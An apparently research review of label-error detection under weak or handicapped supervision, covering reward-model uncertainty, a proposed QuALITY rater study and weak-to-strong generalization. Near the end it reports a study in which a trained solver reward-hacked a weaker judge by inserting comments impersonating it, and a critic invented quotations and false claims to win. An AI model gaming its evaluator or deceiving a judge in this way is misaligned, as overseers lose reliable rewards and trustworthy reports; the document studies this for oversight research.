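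Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, measured what is lost when weak labels are filtered by the labeler's consistency. They sampled ten worked solutions from the labeler for each mathematics problem, took the most common answer as the label, and kept the problem if that answer's share reached a threshold. Label accuracy rose consistently with the threshold, but the remaining problems were easier, with average difficulty on a five-level scale falling from 3.48 to 2.66. Counting and probability also fell from 10.8% of the problems to 4.3%.

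Shi and colleagues try to recover the discarded problems in another stage. After training on the consistent labels, the student answers each discarded problem repeatedly, and the researchers keep its consistent answers. They then train the original large model again on both sets. With Llama 3 8B as the labeler and Llama 3 70B as the student, training on all the labels without a filter gave 75.2% accuracy on the GSM8K test.

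| Threshold for the labeler's answers | Consistent labels only | Plus all the student's answers to discarded problems | Plus only its consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 79.6% | 80.7% |

The filter itself added 4 to 5 points. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, or about three of the 1,319 test questions, which is too few to show on its own that strict filtering does harm. The fall in difficulty is a more direct measurement. Shi and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied considerably between tasks. They had no automatic way to set it, so their best results depend on using true answers to choose it.

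A consistency filter can't remove mistakes that the labeler always makes. Suppose a labeler answers 1,000 questions. It is consistently right on 500, consistently wrong on 100, and answers the other 400 inconsistently, getting half of them wrong. Discarding those 400 lowers the error rate from 30% to about 17%, but the 100 consistent errors remain. Shi and colleagues' relabeling helps with the 400 discarded questions but also leaves these 100 errors in the training set.

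Guo and Yang suggest that their method could work with human annotators because it needs only answers. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that annotators' biases and differences in expertise could cause problems. People also remember questions, so a rater might repeat an earlier answer from memory, which would be little evidence of how sure they were.

### Flagging labels with a model trained on them

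The scores discussed so far come mostly from the labeler. In *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification*, Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues (2024) instead trained image classifiers on faulty labels and used the classifiers' predictions to find the errors, as a developer would have to do with a reward model. They changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels in four public datasets, usually to a similar class, such as car to truck or cat to dog, and used fourfold cross-validation.

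Jakubik and colleagues started from confident learning, which flags a label when the model gives another class a high enough probability. They replaced the model's ordinary probabilities with an average over five runs, switching off a random part of the network in each run. This is Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less computation. They also counted an image as evidence of mislabeling only if the entropy of its prediction was no higher than the average for images with the same label.

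This rule treats a label as suspicious when the model confidently predicts a different answer, and it does not count disagreements where the model is uncertain. A developer who rechecks the least certain cases uses uncertainty in the opposite way.

The entropy rule reduced false alarms. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed, it raised the share of flagged labels that were wrong from 41% to 63%, while the share of wrong labels found fell from 88% to 84%. Counting votes among the five runs without the entropy rule raised the share of correct flags by only 3 points.

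The results were much worse on harder datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and 50,000 training images, so changing 5% of the labels makes 2,500 wrong. With the entropy rule, the method flagged 9,425 images, of which about 1,930 were wrongly labeled and about 7,500 were correctly labeled. Removing all the flagged images still raised the final accuracy slightly, from 69.6% to 70.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, removal lowered accuracy at every error rate, for example from 59.8% to 57.7% with 5% of labels changed. Across the four datasets, detection was better where the model was initially more accurate, which would be expected if a model can detect a wrong label only when it can predict the right one. However, four datasets are few, and their classes differ in other ways.

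These errors are also mild compared with those of a handicapped rater. Even at the 20% rate, about four fifths of the cars keep the right label, so the changes act much like random flips. Jakubik and colleagues did not study errors that depend on the individual image, such as calling every car with a roof rack a truck.

### Labeler uncertainty and reward-model uncertainty

A labeler's uncertainty is how much its answer to one question would vary, or how likely that answer is to be wrong given its activations. A reward model's uncertainty depends on what it learned from all the recorded labels. Either can be high while the other is low. Suppose a labeler chooses the worse answer in 6 of 10 attempts whenever a citation looks impressive, and the developer records its most common choice. The labeler's uncertainty is high, at 0.97 bits, but every recorded label for such cases is wrong, so a reward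 model learns to prefer the worse answer with near certainty. A labeler may also be consistent on each of two similar questions but pick the better answer in one and the worse answer in the other. If the reward model can't distinguish the questions, it predicts 50% for both, even though the labeler's answer to each question never varies.

The evidence from *Trust Functions*, Guo and Yang, and the labeler's ten solutions in Shi and colleagues' work shows that a weak model's internal state or consistency can often identify its wrong labels. It doesn't show that a reward model trained on those labels would be uncertain about them, because a reward model usually receives only the labeler's final choice.

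Jakubik and colleagues' classifiers, trained on faulty labels, could find artificial label errors in image data, mainly where the classifiers were already accurate. Shi and colleagues trained a student on a weak labeler's answers, then had it answer the problems whose weak labels had been discarded. Keeping only the student's consistent answers improved the final model by 0.9 to 2.7 points over keeping all of them, which suggests that its consistent answers were more likely to be right. This doesn't test whether the student was uncertain where the labeler had been wrong, since the labeler's answers to those problems were no longer in the data. Neither study used reward models.

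Filtering out labels that the labeler was uncertain about can also remove the errors that a reward model's uncertainty would detect. Take the 1,000 labels from the labeler that wavers on 400 questions, and suppose a reward model can recognise those questions. It predicts 50% on them and is certain elsewhere, so its uncertainty detects the 300 errors with an AUROC of 0.69. If the developer filters out the 400 first, label accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, but the reward model's AUROC on the remaining labels is 0.50, because it is as certain about the 100 errors that the labeler always repeats as it is about the 500 correct labels.

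## The cases compared, and the experiment that would test uncertainty directly

The table lists the experiments with human raters first, then those with weak labelers, then those in which researchers altered the labels themselves.

| Experiment | Handicap | Source of truth | Label gap | Random or systematic errors | Reward model trained on the labels | Its uncertainty scored against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
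| Bowman and colleagues | Non-experts on exam questions; five minutes for a story | Answer keys | 43% and 51% alone, 25% and 23% with an assistant | Both, many shared | No | No |
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds for a story | Untimed readers | 52% | Both | No | No |
| Parrish and colleagues | 90 seconds or five minutes for a story | Untimed readers | 19–22% of answers given, at five minutes | Both | No | No |
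| Michael and colleagues | Story hidden | Untimed readers | 16% in debate, 26% in consultancy | Not separated | Only by Arnesen and colleagues | No |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | Story hidden | Untimed readers | 12% in debate, 22% in consultancy | Not separated | Only by later groups | No |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Story hidden from the judges whose verdicts they reused | Untimed readers | 12–26% | Not separated | Yes, one model | No |
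| Wen and colleagues | Three minutes for a story, ten for a program | Untimed readers; unit tests | 31–43% before the model's training, 46–59% after | Largely systematic | No | No |
| Kenton and colleagues; Elasky and colleagues | Judge weaker than the debaters | Answer keys; unit tests | Varies by task | Not separated | No | No |
| Zhou, Xi and colleagues | Model acting as a non-expert | Full requirements document | 33–52% of requirements missed | Not separated | No | No |
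| Burns and colleagues | Small model | Known answers; human choices | Varies by labeler | Largely systematic | Yes, in one of three kinds of task | No, only its agreement with the labels |
| Le and colleagues | Small model | Recorded preferences | 26% on HelpSteer3, 12% on PKU-SafeRLHF | Not separated | Yes | No |
| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | Small model | Recorded preferences | Varies by task | Not separated | Yes | No |
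| *Trust Functions* | Small model | Answer keys | 47% and 57% on knowledge questions | Largely predictable from activations | No | No, only the labeler's |
| Guo and Yang; Shi and colleagues | Small model | Answer keys | Varies by task | Both | No | No, only the labeler's |
| Coste and colleagues | Flipped labels | Gold reward model | 25% and 35% | Random | Yes, ensembles | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Flipped labels | Original labels | 10–30% | Random | No, they used DPO | No, only conflict with the label |
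| Min and colleagues | Labels changed to favour long or flattering answers | Original human labels | 7% and 4% | Systematic | Yes | Yes, AUROC 0.59 and 0.53 |
| Jakubik and colleagues | Labels swapped, usually for a similar class | Original labels | 5–20% | Mostly random | Image classifiers | Yes, combined with conflict |
| Klie and colleagues | Random changes; ordinary human errors | Corrected labels | 5% in the altered sets | Both | Text classifiers | Yes |

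Experiments with more realistic errors complete fewer of the four steps. Most groups that worked with people stopped after step 1, once they had the labels and the ground truth. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, but on other people's judgments, so they skipped step 2 for the hurried raters. Arnesen and colleagues went furthest with human labels, training a reward model and recording its confidence, but they left out step 4. The groups that trained reward models on a weak labeler's choices left out steps 3 and 4.

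Coste and colleagues left out only step 4. Min and colleagues were the only ones to complete all four steps with a reward model. They had planted the errors themselves, and the model had been trained on the labels it scored.

Two other methods come close to the full sequence. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how closely an annotator's choices probably match their true values. In a setting where unreliable feedback was likely, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those trained by existing methods. This result concerns the models' preferences, whereas a test of uncertainty would check whether the models are less sure about the comparisons that annotators got wrong.

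*RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on labels from a language model and measures the margin by which the reward model favours each labeled choice. The researchers expect the labeler's mistakes to have low margins, because the reward model can't learn the features of comparisons that the labeler misjudged. This should hold when the labeler guesses, but a mistake that it makes every time would have a high margin.

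### The comparisons and the raters

QuALITY suits a direct test because it has an answer key from untimed readers, and because hiding the passage and limiting the time each produce large label gaps on it. The study would use 4,000 questions, each with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. One language model would write a short argument for each answer, with verified quotations and the same length limit. Raters would then choose between the two answers after seeing the arguments, which is close to what they do for ordinary reward models.

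Different people would rate the same 4,000 comparisons under three conditions:

- with the passage and no time limit
- without the passage
- with the passage and a time limit

All raters would see the same arguments, so the conditions would differ only in the handicap. Hurried raters would get one question per passage, because a second question would give them more time with the passage than the limit allows. Raters who don't see the passage would also get one question per passage, because quotations from one question can help with another.

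A pilot should set the time limit. Three minutes is a sensible starting point, since the readers in Wen and colleagues' study used the full three minutes.

Untimed raters need their own condition because they also make mistakes, some of which come from bad questions. When Pang and colleagues built QuALITY, untimed readers judged 92.8% of the hard questions and 95.1% of the easy ones to be answerable and unambiguous. Before collecting any labels, the experimenter can drop the questions that most readers rejected. The readers also reported that 81.3% of the hard questions required at least a long paragraph or two of the passage. Hurried raters should do worst on these questions if the time limit is causing their errors.

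In the two handicapped conditions, a second person would rate 2,000 of the comparisons to measure how far raters share their mistakes. The reward model would not train on these second labels. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, both would be wrong on about 80 of the 2,000 comparisons if they err independently, and on 400 if they always make the same mistakes.

The handicapped conditions need 12,000 verdicts, which would take 600 hours at three minutes each. The untimed readers might add another 200 hours. Wen and colleagues' human study took 150 hours. At the $1.50 to $3 they paid readers per verdict, the handicapped verdicts would cost $18,000 to $36,000.

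### The reward models and their inputs

The experimenter would split the 4,000 comparisons into four parts of 1,000, keeping all questions on one passage in the same part. For each set of labels, an ensemble of five reward models would train on three parts and score the fourth, rotating until every part is scored. Each label's uncertainty would then come from models that had seen neither the label nor its passage. Training would stop when agreement with held-out labels from the same raters peaked, because stopping at peak accuracy against the answer key would leak the correct answers into step 2.

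Three thousand training labels may be too few. Gao and colleagues' proxies did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 clean comparisons, and handicapped labels are less informative than clean ones. The experimenter should also train on 1,000 and 2,000 labels. If agreement with held-out labels is still rising steeply at 3,000, the study needs more labels before its uncertainty figures are very informative.

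The ensemble should start from a plain pretrained language model. The results in *RewardUQ* favour a model already tuned for reward modeling, but such a model has learned from raters who weren't handicapped. The pretrained model may have seen QuALITY's questions and answers during pretraining, so the experimenter should first test it without the passages. It should score about 50%, as the model judges without the story did in the debate experiments.

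Wen and colleagues' reward models were missing the story, which shows why the inputs need checking. QuALITY's longest passage has 7,759 tokens, its longest question 103 and its longest answer option 75. A model limited to 8,192 tokens would have only 255 left for the argument and the instructions, so some inputs would probably be cut. Tokenizers also split text differently, so a direct check is safer than a calculation. Chandna and colleagues put a marker at the end of each programming problem, cut the text to the permitted length and looked for the marker. The same check works for passages. The experimenter can also remove the passages from the trained ensemble's inputs, and if its accuracy doesn't fall, it wasn't using them.

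For each set of labels, a second ensemble would train without the passage. Developers' reward models can't always check an answer against its source, and comparing the two ensembles would show how much the flags depend on that check. With three sets of labels, two kinds of input, four rotations and five members per ensemble, the study would require 120 training runs.

As a positive control, the experimenter also flips 20% of the untimed raters' labels at random and trains another ensemble on the resulting labels. A reward model that has learned the task should contradict most of the flipped labels. If it doesn't, the training has failed, and the experimenter can't conclude anything about uncertainty from an AUROC of 0.5 in the other conditions.

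### The three flags

For each comparison, member k of the ensemble gives answer A a probability p_k of being preferred, and p is the average over the five members. The three scores are:

Ensemble disagreement = standard deviation of p_k across the members

Closeness to 50% = 1 − |2p − 1|

Conflict with the label = 1 − (average probability of the recorded choice)

Suppose the members' probabilities for A are 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, and the rater picked B. Disagreement is 0.05, closeness to 50% is 0.30 and conflict is 0.85. Peters and colleagues describe low confidence and conflict with the recorded label as signs of annotation error, and the study would show which sign detects the errors each handicap causes.

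*RewardUQ* calculates an ensemble's spread separately for each answer's score. Using probabilities for each pair of answers instead avoids the scale problems of raw scores. The experimenter should choose the formulas before looking at the answer key. Raters would also state their confidence, which the reward models would never receive. Their stated confidence serves as a benchmark because a developer could collect it without training an ensemble.

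### How many wrong labels the study needs

An AUROC calculated from few errors can be far from its true value. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived a formula for its standard error, originally for radiologists comparing ways of reading scans. Let θ be the true AUROC, w the number of wrong labels and r the number of right ones:

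SE = √( [θ(1 − θ) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (w × r) )

Q₁ = θ / (2 − θ)

Q₂ = 2θ² / (1 + θ)

Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong labels both rank above a random right one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random wrong label ranks above two random right ones. The formulas for both assume a particular shape for the score distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes change the result very little.

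At an AUROC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538, Q₂ is 0.576 and θ² is 0.49. With 200 wrong and 800 right labels, the numerator is 0.21 + 199 × 0.048 + 799 × 0.086, or about 78.9. Dividing by 200 × 800 = 160,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.022.

| Wrong labels | Right labels | Standard error at AUROC 0.70 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 0.044 | 0.61–0.79 |
| 90 | 910 | 0.032 | 0.64–0.76 |
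| 200 | 800 | 0.022 | 0.66–0.74 |
| 800 | 3,200 | 0.011 | 0.68–0.72 |

The standard error depends mostly on the number of wrong labels. With 50 of them, it stays above 0.041 however many right labels the experimenter adds. The second row shows what 1,000 comparisons would yield from untimed readers who are wrong 9% of the time. The third shows what one of the four parts would yield at a label gap of 20%, and the fourth shows all 4,000 comparisons together. The 20% is a guess based on the gaps of 12% to 26% in the hidden-story experiments, and a pilot should check it.

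The last row is too optimistic because the formula assumes that the cases are independent. Questions on the same passage are related, since a confusing story can make both the raters and the reward model worse on all of them. With about 17 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.06 between them, the standard error would rise by roughly 40%, to about 0.016. The experimenter can estimate the standard error directly by repeatedly drawing whole passages at random and recalculating the AUROC each time.

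Comparing two flags takes more data than testing one. By Hanley and McNeil's figures, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.75 requires 652 wrong and 652 right labels for each flag, if each is tested on its own cases. They warn that these numbers don't apply when both methods score the same cases, as the three flags would. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) gives the correction for shared cases. If both AUROCs have a standard error of 0.022, the standard error of their difference is 0.031 when they are uncorrelated and 0.014 when their correlation is 0.8.

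### Which results would count for and against

An AUROC is easier to judge when translated into rechecked labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and an expert rechecks the 100 most suspicious. If the scores for right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, the expert finds this many errors:

| AUROC of the flag | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels found in 100 checks | 20 | 31 | 45 |

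At an AUROC of 0.60, the expert finds about 50% more errors than by checking at random, which is a reasonable minimum for a flag that requires training five models. With a standard error of 0.016, an observed AUROC of 0.63 or more would show that the flag exceeds this minimum, and 0.57 or less would show that it falls short.

Ensemble disagreement or closeness to 50% would be worth using as a flag if it reached an AUROC of 0.63 in both handicapped conditions and beat the raters' own stated confidence. It should also work on the errors that raters share. To test this, the experimenter takes the double-rated comparisons and measures how well the flag separates those both raters got wrong from those both got right. If both are wrong on 200 of the 2,000, the standard error is again about 0.022. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on this test would be the strongest evidence for using uncertainty, because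 the earlier analysis predicts that a reward model reproduces shared mistakes with high confidence.

An AUROC of 0.57 or less in either condition would count against using uncertainty as a general flag, and one below 0.5 would mean that it tends to send experts to correct labels instead of errors. A middling result is quite likely. The flag might reach 0.65 overall but only 0.5 on the shared errors, which would mean that it detects guesses but not the mistakes raters make consistently. A developer could still use it to remove noise, but couldn't treat the reward model's confidence as evidence that the labels are right.

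Conflict with the label should be assessed separately from uncertainty. If it catches rater errors while both uncertainty scores fail, developers should recheck contradicted labels, but the result would not support using uncertainty. If it works only for the ensembles that have the passage, the reward model is correcting raters with information they lacked. None of these results would settle whether the flag works when raters judge systems more capable than themselves.

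### A cheaper version with existing data

Part of this experiment is possible without new raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale. An experimenter could train an ensemble on the crowdworkers' labels, treat the experts' choice as correct where the two experts agree, and calculate the same three flags. Few other datasets allow this. In PRISM, for example, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rate the same answers.

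In *Whose Gold?*, the two groups of raters disagreed substantially on individual comparisons but ranked the six models identically. A developer who checked only the rankings would have concluded that the groups were interchangeable, so a test of uncertainty has to score the flags one comparison at a time.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses MultiPref differently, along with three similar datasets. It turns the annotators' votes on each comparison into a share, such as 75% for answer A, and trains reward models to predict a spread as well as a score. One of its baselines trains only on the majority's choice, which discards the split. An ensemble for the cheaper test should likewise train on individual votes, because a majority label hides the doubt that closeness to 50% is meant to detect.

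MultiPref is a weaker test than the QuALITY study because nobody imposed a limit on its crowdworkers and there is no answer key to check its experts against. When an expert and a crowdworker disagree about a chat answer, they may want different things from it. If reward-model uncertainty fails to flag the crowdworkers' apparent errors, it may be missing real errors, or many of the apparent errors may be differences in taste. Only questions with known answers can distinguish these explanations.

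## How far the manufactured gaps resemble raters facing superhuman systems

Even if uncertainty caught most of the errors in the QuALITY study, those would be the errors of people who lacked a passage or the time to read it. Developers want to know whether uncertainty also catches the errors of people judging a system that outperforms every expert. Nobody can test that directly, because nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers can still examine how the two situations differ, and whether each difference makes uncertainty look better or worse in experiments than it would be in use.

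### Copying people is easier than copying small models

A large language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so it should become very good at predicting what people think and say, but nothing in its pretraining teaches it to predict a smaller model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. A future model trained on people's labels may easily predict the rater's verdict, and training would reward it for giving that verdict instead of a better one.

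Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of a small labeler's mistakes, but this advantage almost vanished when every prompt included the labeler's opinion, which made the mistakes trivial to copy. They therefore warn that their set-up may overstate how well a strong model generalizes from weak labels.

If a reward model predicted raters perfectly, then wherever most raters make the same mistake, the labels that conflict with the model would be the correct ones. Flagging labels that conflict with the model therefore probably looks more effective in today's experiments than it would be with such a model. Flagging predictions close to 50% could become more effective, because a model that predicts people well also predicts where they hesitate or split, but it would still miss every mistake that nearly all raters make.

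Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest current models. If the results resembled those from small labelers, the differences between people and small models would matter less. Adults could supply the answer key, so an experimenter could score all three flags. They did not run this test, and it would leave some doubts. Most text comes from adults, so a model may predict a child's mistakes less well than an adult's. The model has also read adult answers that the children don't know.

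### Answers the model has already read

Burns and colleagues call this last problem pretraining leakage. Their models had almost certainly seen simple science questions like those in SciQ, at least in some form, before they were trained on weak labels. A superhuman model may have learned its best skills through trial and error, without ever reading an example of a superhuman judgment. Burns and colleagues expect skills learned this way to be harder to draw out.

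It is quite easy to elicit what current models learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of seven language tasks, showing the largest models five solved examples worked about as well as training them on correct labels. They suspect that leakage from pretraining data helps such prompting more than it helps training, which is one reason they concentrated on training.

Leakage also affects debate experiments. The questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* concern developments that few people follow, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Before reading any debate, human judges picked the true one of two statements 48% of the time, while model judges without special instructions picked it 80% of the time.

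How much a strong student improves on a weak labeler depends on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that without pretraining, random noise keeps the student from learning from the labeler at all, and that pretraining gives it a starting point from which training can overcome the labeler's systematic errors. In tests on hundreds of saved language models, the ability to improve on the labeler appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining progressed. The tests don't show whether the models needed general skill or needed to have read the answers during pretraining.

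In Burns and colleagues' image experiment, AlexNet labeled pictures for students built on DINO. DINO learned from images without labels, so pretraining had shown the students no examples of the classification task. They still recovered about half of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that of students trained on correct labels, which suggests that a weak labeler can draw out a skill the student never saw demonstrated.

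This only partly answers the leakage objection. People invented the classes for things they can see, whereas a judgment about whether a complicated plan is safe may not match any pattern so visible in the data. The researchers also kept DINO's features fixed, but training a whole reward model can overwrite its features. They reported accuracy and didn't measure whether the students were less certain where AlexNet was wrong.

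Leakage probably makes all three flags look better than they would without it. A reward model trained on text containing the right answer may contradict a rater's mistake or be uncertain about it, and ensemble members may disagree because they retain different amounts of that text. Without leakage, the members would have only the raters' labels to learn from.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

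A judge who hasn't read the story knows that something is missing, and nearly all the human judges in the hidden-story debates started close to 50%. People who know they lack a fact tend to guess, and guesses are the errors that are easiest to detect from reward-model uncertainty. But someone reviewing a million lines of code from a superhuman system, an example from Burns and colleagues, may lack the concepts needed to see the flaw, so the code may look fine to them.

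This can change the AUROC even when the label gap stays the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, judges guessed on 200, got 100 of those wrong, and all made the same error on another 100. Uncertainty then had an AUROC of 0.69. Now suppose a mistaken idea makes judges sure of their answers on half of the 200 comparisons where they had guessed, and those answers are right half the time. They still get 200 labels wrong in total, but the AUROC falls to 0.59. If the mistaken idea covers all 200, no comparison looks doubtful and the AUROC is 0.50.

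*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* shows that people who are wrong more often may be no less confident. Participants first stated a general belief, for example about whether anyone has built supersonic aircraft, and then chose between two specific statements, one that followed from the true belief and one from the false belief. In the main debate condition, the 47 people with the right general belief chose correctly 62% of the time and rated their confidence at 55 out of 100. The 45 with the wrong belief chose correctly only 20% of the time and rated theirs at 61. Which group was more confident varied in other conditions. In the single-expert condition, for instance, both groups rated their confidence at about 57 before hearing the expert's argument, though the group with the wrong belief was again wrong more often.

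Confidence was somewhat more useful after debates. Across the main debate condition and the group-discussion experiments, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% when confidence was at least 85, which was the case for 27.6% of judgments. Flagging judgments below that cut-off as likely errors gives an AUROC of about 0.58.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may face data that is unfamiliar as well as complex, which makes their supervision even weaker. Its method trains a strong model on labels from several weak models and adjusts the weight of each one during training. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the best labeler without being told which one that was. This is encouraging if raters are weak in different ways, but it would not help if they all lacked the same concept.

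Experimenters can make a deficit harder for raters to notice by cutting the decisive paragraph from a story and presenting the rest as complete, or by recruiting people who hold a known misconception. Elasky and colleagues' judges had the full text but were less able than the system they judged. These designs are closer to the real problem than telling raters that a passage is hidden. That disclosure makes reward-model uncertainty look better at catching their errors than it would be with superhuman systems.

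### People and models as raters

Small models are convenient raters, but they may make different errors from people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested both on the same set of debates. Two debaters each defended one statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited people online, kept 507 responses across five experiments, and gave each person only one debate.

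The model judges needed an extra step because they already chose correctly so often. In some runs the researchers therefore instructed each model to hold a general belief, true in half the runs and false in the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Before debate, with an instructed belief | After debate, with an instructed belief |
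|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3 | 57.6 | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 51.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | | |

Debate's gain in human accuracy is statistically significant. It changed a wrong choice to a right one for 21% of the people and a right choice to a wrong one for 4%. When a single expert argued for an assigned answer instead, human accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. Ordinary ratings may have the same problem, since a person usually reads one persuasive answer with no opponent.

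However, the people who read debates happened to start below chance, so part of their gain may be a return to the average. With 92 people, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes chance. The pooled figure of 61.3% is better evidence that people ended above chance. The results for models are also more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved significantly without an instructed belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly with one. Gemma-3-4B got significantly worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not significant.

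The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to overturn a belief. If so, the difference between people and models may come mainly from what they knew at the start. A person who has never heard of exascale computing can learn from the argument, whereas a model that has read about it but is instructed to believe otherwise is acting out a handicap. The researchers also instructed the model to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave good reasons, and they acknowledge that models may see a conflict there.

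Instructed errors are also more uniform than people's. The models' specific choices matched the general belief in their instructions 87% of the time, whereas people's choices matched their own beliefs 67% of the time. If a model with a false instructed belief labeled a reward model's training data, nearly all the labels on that topic would be wrong in the same direction, and the reward model would confidently predict the wrong choices. Labels from a mixed group of people would be divided, which would move the reward model's predictions toward 50%. Experiments with instructed beliefs therefore make uncertainty look worse at catching errors than it would be with people who disagree among themselves.

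Burns and colleagues' labelers probably bias the results in the other direction, because they were better calibrated than people judging work beyond their ability are likely to be. A test that uses small models in place of people can err either way, depending on how the experimenter induced the models' errors.

### A rater whom the system learns to exploit

The answers in the four-step test don't change in response to the raters' mistakes. In practice, the developer trains a system to earn high ratings, and the system's answers change to suit the rater's weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' study, programmers and readers approved more wrong answers after the system was trained this way, under the same time limits.

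Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, followed this process through a whole training run. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a language model's verdicts as the reward. In their baseline, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved competition-style mathematics problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to evaluate the judge.

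They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge approved, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejected. An invented set of 100 answers, of which 60 are right at both times, shows what exploitation looks like:

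| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Average approval | Label gap | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 55 of 60 | 15 of 40 | 70% | 20% | 0.58 |
| Late in training | 58 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 93% | 37% | 0.18 |

The solver has learned no mathematics, yet its reward has risen by a third. In the experiment's baseline, reward likewise rose while MCC fell, and accuracy on new problems eventually declined too. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

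Kenton and colleagues then handicapped the judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve a problem itself. The solver exploited this judge faster. They added a critic, trained alongside the solver and rewarded when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's MCC was more stable with a critic, and more stable still when the solver could reply to the criticism. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with only a critic. The paper plots these results but gives no table of values.

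The critic also learned to exploit the weakened judge. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals for emphasis. When its criticism had no length limit, even the ordinary judge sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to such exploitation by default unless the designers restrict the players. With a limit of 50 to 150 words, debate gave the ordinary judge's solver a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers.

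Uncertainty therefore catches errors better on a fixed set of answers than it would during training. Suppose a reward model gives several wrong answers probabilities of being preferred that range from 0.4 to 0.95. Training pushes the system toward the answer at 0.95, whose entropy is 0.29 bits, and away from those near 0.5, whose entropy is close to 1 bit, so the errors that remain are the ones the reward model is confident about.

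These errors are also likely to be systematic. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training on a fifth of the problems. With the smaller set, the solver that learned from true answers earned much more reward on training problems than on new ones, but for the solver that learned from the judge, this gap grew only a little. They suggest that the same flaws in the judge appear on many problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A reward model can learn to favour a trick that works on every question.

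An experimenter can add this pressure to the test by training a model against the finished ensemble, having handicapped raters label the new answers, and scoring the three flags against the truth a second time. The experiment with the mathematics judge already had much of the data needed, since the split among the eight votes measures the judge's uncertainty. Kenton and colleagues reported the average vote and the MCC, but not whether the votes were more divided on wrong answers.

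### Truth that someone can check

Every experiment with a label gap needs a source of truth, usually a person or a test that can settle the question, but developers worry most about questions that nobody can settle. Researchers often deliberately choose questions that can be settled. The hidden-story debates used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and the questions about mirror molecules had to have verifiable answers.

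To see what happens when a model learns only from cases raters can judge, Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct first moves of easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The difficulty ratings reflect how often people solve each puzzle. The easy puzzles were rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1300, and the hard ones above 2000. Training on easy puzzles improved accuracy on average, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated about 1500. On the hard puzzles, the models did the same as before this training or slightly worse. The training labels were all correct, so rater error could not explain the lack of improvement.

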